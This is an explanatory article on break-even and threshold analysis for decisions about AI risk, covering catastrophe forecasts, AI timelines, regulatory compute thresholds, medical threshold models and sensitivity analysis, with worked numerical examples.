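# Threshold and break-even analysis for AI strategy decisions

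## What a break-even point is

Break-even analysis is a way of choosing between two actions when nobody knows how likely some important event is. The analyst works out how likely the event would have to be for the actions to be equally good. This is the break-even point, also called the break-even probability or threshold. Which action to take then depends on whether the decision-maker thinks the event is more or less likely than that. The method suits decisions about advanced AI because expert forecasts differ enormously. If all the plausible forecasts fall on the same side of the break-even point, the decision-maker may not have to work out which expert is right.

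The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The walker has two possible actions, taking it or leaving it at home, and can't control the weather. Each combination of action and weather produces an outcome. A payoff (philosophers usually say "utility") is a number for how good an outcome is. In this example, the payoffs are 5 for being dry but encumbered, 0 for being wet, and 10 for being dry with free hands.

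| | Rain | No rain | Expected value at a 60% chance of rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 10 | 4 |

The last column gives each action's expected value, which is the average of its possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. At a 60% chance of rain, leaving the umbrella has a 0.6 chance of a payoff of 0 and a 0.4 chance of 10, so its expected value is 4. Taking it yields 5 in any weather, so the walker should take it. As the chance of rain falls, the expected value of leaving the umbrella rises to 4.5 at 55% and 5 at 50%, and below 50% leaving it is the better choice. The break-even probability is therefore 50%. If the forecast moved from 60% to 90%, or to 52%, the walker should still take the umbrella, because both forecasts are above 50%.

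The encyclopedia then changes the payoffs to 4 for encumbered, 2 for wet and 8 for free, and keeps the forecast at 60%. Leaving the umbrella is now worth 4.4 against 4 for taking it, so leaving it becomes the better choice. The outcomes are still in the same order, but carrying the umbrella is now only a third of the way from the worst outcome to the best, instead of halfway. Carrying is therefore a bigger nuisance relative to getting wet, and the break-even probability rises to two-thirds. Doubling every payoff, or adding 100 to each, would not change that probability.

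Payoffs also don't have to track money. The encyclopedia repeats the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli's 1738 example of a lottery ticket that costs 9,000 ducats and offers a 50% chance of winning 20,000. For someone who just counts ducats, the ticket breaks even at a 45% chance of winning, so it is worth buying. A rich man can reason that way and is right to buy it. For a pauper, losing 9,000 ducats would hurt far more than gaining 11,000 would help, so his break-even chance is above 50% and he is right to decline.

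The method draws on business accounting and decision theory. In accounting, the break-even point is the quantity of sales at which a firm covers its costs. A firm with fixed costs of 100,000 dollars that earns 5 dollars per unit after variable costs must sell 20,000 units to break even. Karl Bücher and Johann Friedrich Schär developed this analysis, and Walter Rautenstrauch, an engineering professor at Columbia University, coined the term "break-even point". Decision theory contributed the idea of weighting payoffs by their probabilities, which the encyclopedia article *Decision Theory* traces from Blaise Pascal and Bernoulli through Frank Ramsey to Leonard Savage's *Foundations of Statistics*. In 1975 and 1980, the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer applied this idea to medicine, asking how probable a disease must be before treating the patient does more good than harm. Governments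 also use break-even analysis for rules whose main benefit they cannot give a monetary value.

### Three decisions about AI

A donor is deciding whether to fund a campaign for a pause in developing the most advanced AI or spend the money on something else, such as technical safety research. The donor is uncertain how likely a catastrophe is if development continues without a pause. If the chance is very small, a pause would mostly delay the benefits of AI. If it is large, the campaign may be the best use of the money even if it will probably fail. The break-even point is the probability in between at which the two uses are equally good.

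A research organisation may have to choose between putting its people on work that pays off slowly, such as training a new generation of researchers, and work that pays off within a year or two, such as safeguards for existing systems. The uncertain quantity is the date advanced AI arrives, so the break-even point is also a date, called the crossing date. The slow plan is better only if advanced AI arrives after the crossing date, because it needs that long to overtake the near-term plan.

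The last case is a government deciding whether to adopt a regulation. Officials can estimate what compliance will cost, but the main benefit is a lower chance of a disaster that nobody knows how to price. The uncertain quantity is therefore the yearly probability of that disaster without the rule, and the break-even point is the lowest probability at which the rule repays its cost.

All three differ from the umbrella, which has no effect on rain, because a pause or a regulation is meant to make the catastrophe less likely. The definition of expected value in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows for this by weighting each outcome by its probability given the action. An AI decision therefore involves at least two probabilities of catastrophe, one with the action and one without it, and people who quote a single figure often don't make clear which one they mean.

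### What "10%" can mean

A catastrophe probability, often called p(doom), is the chance that advanced AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites estimates ranging from 99%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, to effectively zero, by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks. There is no standard method for making these estimates. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), each one reflects a person's judgment about timing, the difficulty of controlling AI and the quality of governance, and "doom" may mean extinction, the permanent disempowerment of humanity or the collapse of civilisation.

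Even people who quote the same number may be forecasting different things. *Stop talking about p(doom)*, an essay that recommends dropping the term, notes that it can mean the chance that AI kills everyone within five to ten years, within 80 to 200 years, or, assuming someone builds a superintelligence, shortly afterward. Enough estimates fall near 10% to compare them directly. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at the AI company Anthropic, gave one in September 2026, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The philosopher Toby Ord gave another in his book *The Precipice*, as Fodor (2020) recounts in a critical review. Two more come from the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey of May and June 2026, and from the panel of 272 experts behind MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial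 Intelligence*.

| Who | Figure | By when | Given what | Counting which outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, in Axios | Over 10% | Within a decade | No condition | Human extinction |
| Ord, in Fodor | About 10% | Within a century | No condition | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 10% | 2100 | Rapid AI progress by 2030 | AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years |
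| MIT | At least 10% for each of 18 kinds of risk | 2030 | No new AI-specific safeguards | More than a million deaths, 100 billion dollars in damage, or comparable intangible harm |

The choice of which outcome to count makes the largest difference to a decision. Suppose a programme costs 20 billion dollars and would certainly prevent a disaster. If the disaster would cause 100 billion dollars of damage, the bottom of the MIT range, the programme breaks even at a probability of 20%, so a 10% risk does not justify it. If the disaster is human extinction, eight billion deaths come to 8 trillion dollars even at 1,000 dollars a life, which is far too low, and the break-even probability drops to 0.25%.

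Dates and conditions matter nearly as much. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the same panel forecast the same catastrophe for different dates and rates of AI progress. If progress is slow, the median expert puts the chance at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid, the figures are 1%, 5% and 10%. The highest figure is 125 times the lowest. A policy with a break-even probability of 3% by 2050 would be worth adopting in the rapid case but not in the slow one, so anyone using these forecasts also needs to estimate how likely rapid progress is. Changing the outcome changes the forecast even more. The median expert gives a 62% chance that, by 2050, an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does 100 billion dollars in damage.

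"Given what" also covers what people do about the danger. The MIT panel judged that 18 of 24 kinds of risk had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic results if companies and governments added no new safeguards. With practical, cost-effective safeguards in place, five still met that threshold. If a donor uses the lower estimates to decide whether to fund those same safeguards, the case for funding them will look weaker than it is, because those estimates already assume the safeguards are in place.

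An AI timeline can be misread in the same ways. It is a probability distribution over the date at which a stated level of AI arrives, although people often shorten it to a single year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey conducted in April and May 2026, covers artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

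The condition is easy to overlook. Multiplying by the 80%, which is rough but good enough here, gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and a 50% chance by some date between 2050 and 2065. Forecasters on the website Metaculus expected AGI much sooner. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* puts their average, as of February 2026, at a 25% chance by 2029 and 50% by 2033, using Metaculus's own four-condition definition of AGI.

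Part of such a gap can come from wording rather than real disagreement. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023. Asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, respondents gave a 50% chance by 2047. Asked when every occupation would be fully automatable, which sounds like nearly the same thing, they gave a 50% chance by 2116. Answers also depended on the form of the question. People who named a year for each of several fixed probabilities put even odds of the "every task" milestone 17 years away, while people who named a probability for each of several fixed years put it 34 years away. These dates are old now, but the 69-year gap is still a reason to check that a forecast describes the kind of AI that would make the slow plan useless before comparing it with a crossing date.

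### Compute and capability thresholds

In AI policy, "threshold" usually means something else. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines it as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity, such as the computation used to train a model, with a set value and applies more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. The European Union's AI Act sets the value at 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic steps of computer arithmetic. A model trained with more than that is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer must assess and mitigate risks and report serious incidents (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). A US executive order of 2023 set a reporting requirement at 10²⁶ operations. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that this requirement has been revoked, while the European rule is in force.

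Companies use capability thresholds, which depend on what a model can do. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which all tie stronger security and deployment controls to these thresholds. In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic also promised in its original policy to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next threshold, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, which analyses the substantial rewrite of that policy in February 2026.

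When a model crosses a threshold such as the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, somebody has a duty to act, whether or not acting is worthwhile in that case. A break-even point comes from calculating which action is best for a particular decision-maker, and crossing it creates no duty. A donor and a government with different payoffs will have different break-even points, while the EU threshold is the same for every developer in the European market.

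In principle, a legislature could use break-even analysis to set a compute threshold at the level where the harm averted by scrutiny equals the cost of scrutiny. In practice, the choice also depends heavily on what regulators can measure, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* calls for compromises between that and what ought to attract scrutiny. Training compute is only a rough proxy for danger. In an example from *Beyond Training*, one design needs 10²⁶ training operations to reach a capability, while another that does more of its computing during use needs perhaps 10²⁴. The second model would fall below both the European and the American thresholds.

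The two kinds of threshold also differ near the line. A developer whose training run crosses 10²⁵ operations takes on a whole set of legal duties at once. Near a break-even point, the choice matters less. At a 51% chance of rain, with the first set of payoffs, leaving the umbrella at home is the wrong choice, but it lowers the walker's expected payoff by just a tenth of a point.

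## Calculating the probability at which the best action changes

Suppose a funder can pay 5 for an AI safety programme. A catastrophe would do 1,000 of damage, and the programme would avert 10% of that on average, by making the catastrophe less likely or less severe. The cost and the damage can be in any shared unit, such as billions of dollars. How likely must the catastrophe be for the programme to be worth its cost?

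Call the cost C, the loss L, and the probability of catastrophe without the programme p. The share of the loss that the programme averts is its effectiveness, e. If the funder does nothing, the expected loss is pL. If the funder buys the programme, C is gone whatever happens, and the part of the expected loss that the programme cannot avert, (1 − e)pL, remains. The two actions are equally good when

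pL = C + (1 − e)pL

Subtracting (1 − e)pL from both sides leaves epL = C. In words, the programme breaks even when the loss it averts on average equals its cost. Dividing by eL gives the break-even probability, p*:

p* = C / (eL)

In the example, p* is 5 divided by 100, or 5%. At an 8% chance of catastrophe, the programme averts an expected loss of 8 for a cost of 5, so the funder should buy it. At 3%, it averts an expected loss of only 3, so the funder should not. Doubling the cost doubles the break-even probability, while doubling either the loss or the effectiveness halves it.

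### The same calculation in medicine

Pauker and Kassirer's 1975 formula looks different. It concerns a doctor who has run out of tests and must decide whether to treat a patient who may or may not have a disease. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, derive it from four payoffs, one for each combination of treated or untreated and ill or healthy. The net benefit, B, is how much better off an ill patient is with treatment than without. The net harm, H, is how much worse off treatment leaves a healthy patient. Treatment has a probability p of doing B of good and a probability 1 − p of doing H of harm, so it breaks even when pB = (1 − p)H, which gives

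p* = H / (B + H)

The formula H / (B + H) is equivalent to the safety programme's formula, C / (eL). If no catastrophe is coming, the funder has wasted the cost, so H = C. If one is coming, the programme averts eL but still costs C, so B = eL − C. Adding the two gives B + H = eL, so H / (B + H) = C / (eL). For the safety programme, H is 5 and B is 95, so the threshold is again 5 / 100, or 5%.

*Clinical decision theory* (Habbema, 1995) gives the example of a patient who may have a deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that can break loose and block an artery in the lungs. An untreated patient with a clot has a 10% chance of dying from it. Anticoagulant drugs reduce that patient's risk of death to 2%, but give a patient without a clot a 1% chance of fatal bleeding. The benefit is therefore 8 percentage points and the harm is 1, so the doctor should treat if the chance of a clot is above one in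 nine, or 11.1%. The other formula gives the same answer if the drugs are equally likely to cause fatal bleeding in patients with and without a clot. In that case, C is 1, L is 10 and the drugs avert 90% of the loss, so p* is 1/9.

The formula can also be used in reverse, when a doctor has a probability but can't put numbers on the harms. Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, show that acting is right only if wrongly doing nothing is at least (1 − p)/p times as bad as wrongly acting. At a 20% chance of disease, that ratio is 4. Their example is a healthy woman with bacteria in her urine but no symptoms, who has about a 6% chance of developing a symptomatic infection. To justify treatment, failing to treat her would have to be about 16 times as bad as treating her needlessly. Nixon and colleagues think it is not, so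 they recommend waiting. For an AI catastrophe with a probability of 1%, the ratio is 99. People who can't agree on how bad the catastrophe would be may still agree that it is more than 99 times as bad as a wasted programme.

Doctors often act on a much higher threshold than the formula gives. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed studies of when to treat suspected tuberculosis. The calculated thresholds were around 2% to 3%, but most physicians said they would not treat a patient whose chance of having the disease was below 20% to 50%. One explanation is that doctors feel worse about a death from needless treatment than about a death from a disease they left untreated. To raise a threshold from 3% to 25%, a doctor would have to weigh the harm of needless treatment about eleven times as heavily. That extra weight may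 be a mistake or may reflect the doctor's values, and the formula can't be used to tell which. Similarly, an official who expects more blame for a needless rule than for a disaster nobody prevented has a higher threshold for regulating AI.

### Do nothing, test first or treat

A doctor who can order a test has a third choice besides treating and not treating. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer showed that this choice replaces the single treatment threshold with two. If the probability of disease is below the "testing" threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat, and if it is above the "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. Between the two, the doctor should test and use the result to decide whether to treat.

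If a test never makes a mistake, and T is its price or its risk to the patient, the testing threshold is T/B and the test-treatment threshold is 1 − T/H. *Dichotomous tests* (2018), a chapter of a medical textbook, explains why with a bedside test for influenza that costs 10 dollars. Treating a patient who has flu is worth 100 dollars after paying for the drug (B), and treating anyone else wastes the drug's 60-dollar price (H). If one patient in ten has flu, the doctor spends 100 dollars on tests to find one patient whose treatment is worth 100 dollars, so testing breaks even. It also breaks even if one patient in six does not have flu, because six tests cost 60 dollars and save one 60-dollar course of the drug. The test is worth doing when the chance of flu is between 10% and 83%. Without the test, the doctor should treat when the chance of flu is above 37.5%.

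Habbema applies the same reasoning to venography, an X-ray test that shows with near certainty whether a patient has a clot but kills 0.2% of those who undergo it. The doctor should order it if the chance of a clot is between 2.5% and 80%.

Tests that make mistakes are useful over a narrower range. Let s be the chance that the test is positive for someone with the disease and f the chance that it is positive for someone without it. The two thresholds are then

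testing threshold = (fH + T) / (sB + fH)

test-treatment threshold = ((1 − f)H − T) / ((1 − s)B + (1 − f)H)

With s at 75% and f at 5%, the 10-dollar flu test is worth doing only when the probability of flu before testing is between 17% and 57%. Even a free test would be useless below 4%, where most positive results would be false alarms, and above 70%, where the doctor should treat the patient even after a negative result.

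The same method applies to the safety programme. Suppose a study costing 1 would reveal whether a catastrophe is coming, and the funder can wait for the result. If the study were always right, it would be worth commissioning at any probability between about 1% and 80%. If it were right only three-quarters of the time, whether or not a catastrophe was coming, the range would shrink to between 3% and 10%. The upper limit falls so far because wrongly ruling out a catastrophe would lose the funder a net benefit of 95, while correctly ruling one out would save only the programme's cost of 5.

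### Adding a stronger programme

Now suppose the funder can also buy an expanded version of the programme, which costs 30 and averts 20% of the loss. The funder can buy either version, but not both. The table adds each version's cost to the expected loss that remains, so the lowest number in each row marks the best choice.

| Chance of catastrophe | Do nothing | Modest programme | Strong programme |
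|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 23 | 46 |
| 5% | 50 | 50 | 70 |
| 15% | 150 | 140 | 150 |
| 25% | 250 | 230 | 230 |
| 40% | 400 | 365 | 350 |

Doing nothing is best below 5%, the modest programme from 5% to 25%, and the strong programme above 25%. The formula C/(eL) gives a threshold of 15% for the strong programme, which is correct if the only alternative is to do nothing. But at 15% the modest programme is better than either, so the funder has to ask whether the strong programme's extra benefit is worth its extra cost. The strong programme costs 25 more than the modest one and averts another 10% of the loss, which is 100, so it becomes the better choice at 25/100, or 25%. At 20%, the strong programme is better than doing nothing but worse than the modest programme.

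On a graph with the probability of catastrophe on the horizontal axis and each action's value relative to doing nothing on the vertical axis, doing nothing is a flat line at zero. The modest programme's line starts at −5, because at zero probability the funder only loses the programme's cost. It rises by 1 for each percentage point of risk, reaching zero at 5%. The strong programme's line starts at −30 and rises twice as fast. The two programmes' lines meet at 25%, where both are worth 20 more than doing nothing.

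At any probability, the best action is the one whose line is highest. This is the flat line up to 5%, the modest programme's line from 5% to 25%, and the strong programme's steeper line above 25%. The strong programme's line crosses zero at 15%, but the best action doesn't change there because the modest programme's line is still higher.

Medical treatments often have similar graphs. Glasziou and Irwig write in *An evidence based approach to individualising treatment* (1995) that a treatment's benefit usually increases with the patient's risk, while its harm stays comparatively fixed.

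Because the lines are straight, the upper edge can only get steeper as the probability rises. Each action is therefore best over a single unbroken range of probabilities, if it is ever best. The funder should never buy a third programme that cost 20 and averted 14% of the loss, even though it would be better than doing nothing at any probability above about 14%. It comes closest to the upper edge at 25%, where it is worth 15 and each of the other two is worth 20.

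### Total risk and the risk an action removes

The most common mistake in this kind of analysis is to compare an action's cost with the whole risk instead of the part the action removes. At a 4% chance of catastrophe, the expected loss is 40. The modest programme costs 5 and averts only a tenth of that loss, or 4, so the funder would lose by paying for it, even though the total expected loss is eight times the programme's cost.

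Someone who makes this mistake uses C/L as the break-even probability. For the modest programme that gives 0.5%, a tenth of the correct figure, and the error grows as the programme becomes less effective. If the programme averted only 1% of the loss, its true break-even probability would be 50%, but C/L would still be 0.5%. At an effectiveness of 0.5%, the programme would break even only if the catastrophe were certain, and at any lower effectiveness it would not be justified at any probability.

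The number of attacks at which counterterrorism spending breaks even depends on the share it prevents. In *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, Mueller and Stewart (2014) examined the 75 billion dollars a year that the United States had added to its domestic security spending after the attacks of September 11, 2001. They estimated that an attack like the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing does 500 million dollars of damage. If the extra spending stopped every such attack, it would have to stop 150 a year to break even. If it stopped only half, there would have to be 300 a year without it, and if it stopped a tenth, 1,500. Mueller and Stewart assumed that the extra spending removed 50% of the risk, because older security measures and a more vigilant public already removed another 45%. They concluded that the increase was not justified, since 300 such attacks a year was implausible.

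The same distinction applies to AI. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the roughly $10 million at which US agencies value a life. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the country's annual output per person. Removing half of that risk would be worth $50,000 per person, and removing a hundredth of it would be worth $1,000. Jones's model therefore has one number for the total risk and another for the share that spending can eliminate, which is half in the main scenario. Jones finds that spending at least 1% of national output a year is justified in most scenarios. The exceptions mostly combine a low risk with spending that does little to reduce it.

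The phrase "cuts the risk by 1%" can hide the same mistake. If the chance of catastrophe is 10%, it could mean a cut to 9.9% or to 9%. The smaller cut is worth 1, which is less than the modest programme costs, while the larger is worth 10, which is more. Removing a full percentage point is also worth 10 when the risk is 50%, so a funder who is sure of that effect hardly needs a forecast of the total risk.

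### What the formula takes for granted

The formula C/(eL) uses single figures for C, e and L, which are all uncertain in practice, and it ignores the option of waiting. It also depends on three assumptions that may not hold for AI.

The calculation assumes that the cost, the loss and the effectiveness stay the same at every probability, which keeps the lines on the graph straight. But effectiveness may well vary. If the chance of catastrophe is high because advanced AI is very hard to control, a modest programme may achieve little. Suppose its effectiveness falls steadily from 10% at a risk close to zero to nothing at a risk of 50%. The programme's line then becomes a hump with two break-even points, at about 6% and 44%. The programme is therefore worth buying for a funder who thinks the risk is 20%, but not for one who thinks it is 45%.

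A related error is to count the probability twice. Djulbegovic and colleagues illustrate it with a trial of rivaroxaban, an anticoagulant, in patients who had already had a clot. Another clot formed in 7.1% of untreated patients, and the drug prevented about 81% of these. The calculation put the risk of major bleeding at 4.8%. If a clot and a bleed are equally bad, the doctor should prescribe the drug when the risk of another clot is above 5.9% (4.8% divided by 0.812). But an analyst who also enters the 7.1% as the size of the loss gets a threshold of 83%, because the chance of a clot is then on both sides of the comparison. The funder of the safety programme would make the same error by entering 100, the expected loss at a 10% risk, instead of the full loss of 1,000. The break-even probability would then be 50% instead of 5%.

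The formula also assumes that the programme changes only the expected loss from the catastrophe. Many AI policies would have other effects, such as delaying useful products. Suppose the modest programme would also delay benefits worth 20 if no catastrophe were coming. H then rises from 5 to 25 while B stays at 95, so the break-even probability rises from 5% to about 21%. Useful side effects lower the break-even probability. If the programme instead produced security improvements worth more than 5 even without a catastrophe, it would be worth adopting at any probability. In such cases the medical formula is safer, because the analyst has to estimate B and H separately.

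The formula assumes that one decision-maker pays the whole cost and would suffer the whole loss. Suppose the loss of 1,000 would fall equally on four countries. If one country pays for the modest programme alone and counts only its own loss of 250, its break-even probability is 5 divided by 25, or 20%. At a 10% chance of catastrophe, the programme would be worth 10 to the four countries together, twice its cost, but none of them would gain by paying for it alone. If they agreed to split the cost equally, each would pay 1.25, and the break-even probability for each would again be 5%.

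## Measuring how far a forecast can move before the choice changes

At a 20% chance of catastrophe, the funder should buy the modest safety programme, which costs 5 and averts a tenth of a loss of 1,000. If no other programme is on offer, buying it is right for any forecast from 5% to 100%. This is the range of unchanged choice, meaning the values of a forecast for which the same action stays best. The forecast could fall by 15 percentage points or rise by 80 without changing what the funder should do.

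Adding the strong programme, which costs 30 and averts a fifth of the loss, narrows the range in which the modest programme is best to between 5% and 25%. The forecast can now rise by only 5 points before the choice changes, even though only the list of actions is different. If a funder were choosing among many programmes of gradually increasing size, each might be best over a range only a point or two wide, so almost any revision of the forecast would change the choice. But the change would matter little, because neighbouring programmes are almost equally good near the point where one overtakes the other.

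Some gains are too small to justify a change of plan. If the funder would give up the modest programme only for an option at least 5 better, the range widens to between 0% and 30%. Phillippo, Dias and colleagues (2017), in *Sensitivity of treatment recommendations to bias in network meta‐analysis*, apply a similar method to medical guidelines based on trials of several treatments. For each trial, they calculate how far the result could shift in either direction before the recommended treatment changes, and which treatment would replace it. They can also allow for small gains by counting a change only when another treatment is better by a margin that matters to patients.

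### Distance and plausible movement

A 15-point margin is comfortable only if the forecast is unlikely to move that far. Caldwell and colleagues (2016), in *A threshold analysis assessed the credibility of conclusions from network meta-analysis*, recommend calculating how large an error would change the decision, then asking people who know the field whether an error of that size is plausible. *Using threshold analysis to assess the robustness of public health intervention recommendations* applies a similar check to 15 studies of how to prevent accidents in homes with children under five. In seven of them, the study's 95% confidence interval extended beyond the range in which the recommendation stays the same, so sampling error alone could have changed it. For one study, a 4% fall in the estimated odds ratio would have changed the recommendation.

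Forecasts of an AI catastrophe don't come with confidence intervals of that kind, so the funder can look instead at how much a forecaster has revised past estimates, how far experts disagree, and how much a forecast changes with its assumptions. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert, for instance, put the risk by 2050 five times higher if AI progress is rapid than if it is slow.

Percentage points are a poor unit for measuring changes in small probabilities. Rises from 1% to 4% and from 50% to 53% are both 3 points, but the first quadruples the risk while the second multiplies it by only 1.06. Ratios of probabilities capture this difference, but they understate changes near 100%. A rise from 96% to 99% multiplies the chance of catastrophe by only 1.03, even though it cuts the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 4% to 1%.

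Odds can measure how far a forecast moves when the probability is near 0% or near 100%. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, or p/(1 − p). A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4, and a 5% chance is odds of 1 to 19. Moving from 20% to 5% divides the odds by 4.75, while moving from 20% to 25% multiplies them by only 1.33.

Odds also make it easier to judge how strong the evidence for a revision would have to be. Under Bayes' rule, new evidence multiplies the odds of a catastrophe by the probability of that evidence if a catastrophe is coming, divided by its probability if none is. To lower a 20% forecast to 5%, the evidence would have to be 4.75 times as probable if no catastrophe is coming as if one is. Equally strong evidence would lower a 2% forecast to 0.4%, a drop of only 1.6 points.

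### The chance of crossing

The chance of crossing is the probability that the forecast will pass a break-even point as the decision-maker learns more. To estimate it, the funder has to list the values the forecast might end up at and give each a probability. Suppose a year of research would leave the forecast at one of five values.

| Forecast after a year | Probability | Best choice without the strong programme | Best choice with it |
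|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 10% | Modest | Modest |
| 12% | 30% | Modest | Modest |
| 20% | 30% | Modest | Modest |
| 28% | 20% | Modest | Strong |
| 40% | 10% | Modest | Strong |

The probability-weighted average of these forecasts is 20%, the same as today's forecast. The two must match, because a funder who expected research to raise the forecast on average should raise it now. The chance of crossing the threshold is zero if only the modest programme is available and 30% if the strong programme is available too.

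A forecast can be close to a break-even point and still have little chance of crossing it. The 6% forecast is only a point above the modest programme's threshold, but the choice is safe if no plausible evidence could bring the forecast below 5.5%. In *A Bayesian Approach to Sensitivity Analysis*, Felli and Hazen (1999) found that judging by closeness had misled the analysts of a throat cancer decision. Those analysts had looked at distances to thresholds and named five quantities to which the choice was sensitive. Felli and Hazen gave each quantity in the decision a probability distribution and calculated how much patients would gain, on average, if doctors knew its exact value before choosing. For each of the five, the gain was under 1.2% of the 108 quality-adjusted weeks of life expected from the best treatment, surgery followed by radiation. The quantity most useful to know, the chance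 of disease-free survival after radiation, was not among the five.

Felli and Hazen also object that the chance of crossing the threshold leaves out how much would be lost by choosing wrongly. A funder who stayed with the modest programme instead of choosing the strong one would lose 3 at 28% and 15 at 40%.

### Errors in the cost, effectiveness or loss

The break-even probability, C/(eL), can also change, because the funder may be wrong about the programme's cost, its effectiveness or the size of the loss. One-way sensitivity analysis varies one input at a time and holds the rest fixed. The table does this for the modest programme, with doing nothing as the only alternative. At the original estimates, the programme is worth 15. The forecast varies over the range the funder considered plausible, and the other inputs may be wrong by a factor of three.

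| Input | Estimate | Plausible range | Net value of the programme | Value at which the choice changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 20% | 8% to 40% | 3 to 35 | 5% |
| Cost | 5 | 1.7 to 15 | 18.3 to 5 | 20 |
| Effectiveness | 10% | 3.3% to 30% | 1.7 to 55 | 2.5% |
| Loss | 1,000 | 333 to 3,000 | 1.7 to 55 | 250 |

The last column contains what the British government calls switching values. The programme averts an expected loss of 20 for a cost of 5, so each switching value is a factor of four away from its estimate. Dividing the forecast, the effectiveness or the loss by four, or multiplying the cost by four, makes the benefit equal the cost. For a formula this simple, the ratio of benefit to cost is the margin of error on every input, so no single error smaller than a factor of four makes the programme a bad buy. The funder needs to know which input is most likely to be wrong by that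 much.

HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British guidance on appraising public spending, tells officials to calculate switching values for the option they prefer. It suggests finding the point at which another shortlisted option becomes more attractive and the point at which the preferred option's net value turns negative. For the modest programme, those points are forecasts of 25% and 5% respectively.

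An example project in HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) has an initial investment of £2 million, benefits of £3.54 million and other costs of £958,000. The investment could rise to £2.582 million, an overrun of 29%, before the net value fell to zero. A 40% rise in equipment costs, the worst case in the example, would only lower the net value from £582,000 to £432,000. Whether 29% is a safe margin depends on the kind of project. The Treasury suggests allowing up to 66% for over-optimism about the capital costs of unusual civil engineering works, so such a project with a 29% margin could easily turn out to be a mistake.

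Two-way sensitivity analysis changes two inputs together. TreeAge's software manual *2-way CE sensitivity analysis thresholds using Net Benefits* describes the results as a map, with lines separating the regions where different actions are best. For the modest programme, a small table of break-even probabilities serves the same purpose.

| Effectiveness | Loss of 333 | Loss of 1,000 | Loss of 3,000 |
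|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3% | 45% | 15% | 5% |
| 10% | 15% | 5% | 1.7% |
| 30% | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% |

If the effectiveness and the loss are both a third of their estimates, the programme breaks even at a probability of 45%. That is above every forecast the funder considers plausible, so the funder should not buy it. One-way analysis did not show this because it changed only one estimate at a time. If the cost is also three times its estimate, the break-even probability is 135%, so the programme would not be worth buying even if the catastrophe were certain. If all three errors are instead in the programme's favour, it breaks even at about 0.2%.

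Those extremes are unlikely if the errors are independent. Doubilet, Begg and colleagues (1985), in *Probabilistic sensitivity analysis using Monte Carlo simulation*, describe a method that accounts for this by giving every input a probability distribution, specified by a best estimate and one end of a 95% range, and running the calculation many times with values drawn from those distributions. If the funder is 95% sure that the cost, effectiveness and loss are each within a factor of three, and the errors are independent and equally likely in either direction, the break-even probability has a 95% range of roughly 0.7% to 34%. There is about an 8% chance that it is above 20%. The extremes are more likely if the errors have a common cause, for example if all the estimates come from the programme's promoters.

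A funder who has to decide now should compare the average cost with the average loss averted, and a wide range isn't in itself a reason to turn the programme down. But in this example, doubts about effectiveness and the size of the loss can reverse the choice, though no plausible forecast would. Since settling whether the risk is 8% or 40% wouldn't change the choice, the funder would learn more from finding out whether the programme works.

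### Robustness without probabilities

Sometimes the funder has a best estimate but no credible way to say how likely it is to be wrong by any given amount. The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed info-gap decision theory for this situation. Ben-Haim (2011), in *When is Non-Probabilistic Robustness a Good Probabilistic Bet?*, starts from a best estimate and a minimum acceptable result. The analyst then considers larger and larger departures from the estimate. An action's robustness is the largest departure, h, at which even the worst case is acceptable. If R(a, u) is the result of action a when the uncertain quantity is u, U(h) is the set of values within h of the estimate, and R_c is the minimum acceptable result, then

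robustness of a = the largest h for which R(a, u) ≥ R_c for every u in U(h)

Suppose the forecast probability is 30%, which makes the modest programme worth 25 and the strong one 30. If the funder needs a gain of at least 10, the modest programme provides it as long as the true probability is at least 15%, so the forecast can be too high by a factor of 2. The strong programme needs a probability of at least 20%, so the forecast can be too high by a factor of only 1.5. With robustness measured by this factor, info-gap analysis favours the modest programme, even though the strong one has a higher expected value.

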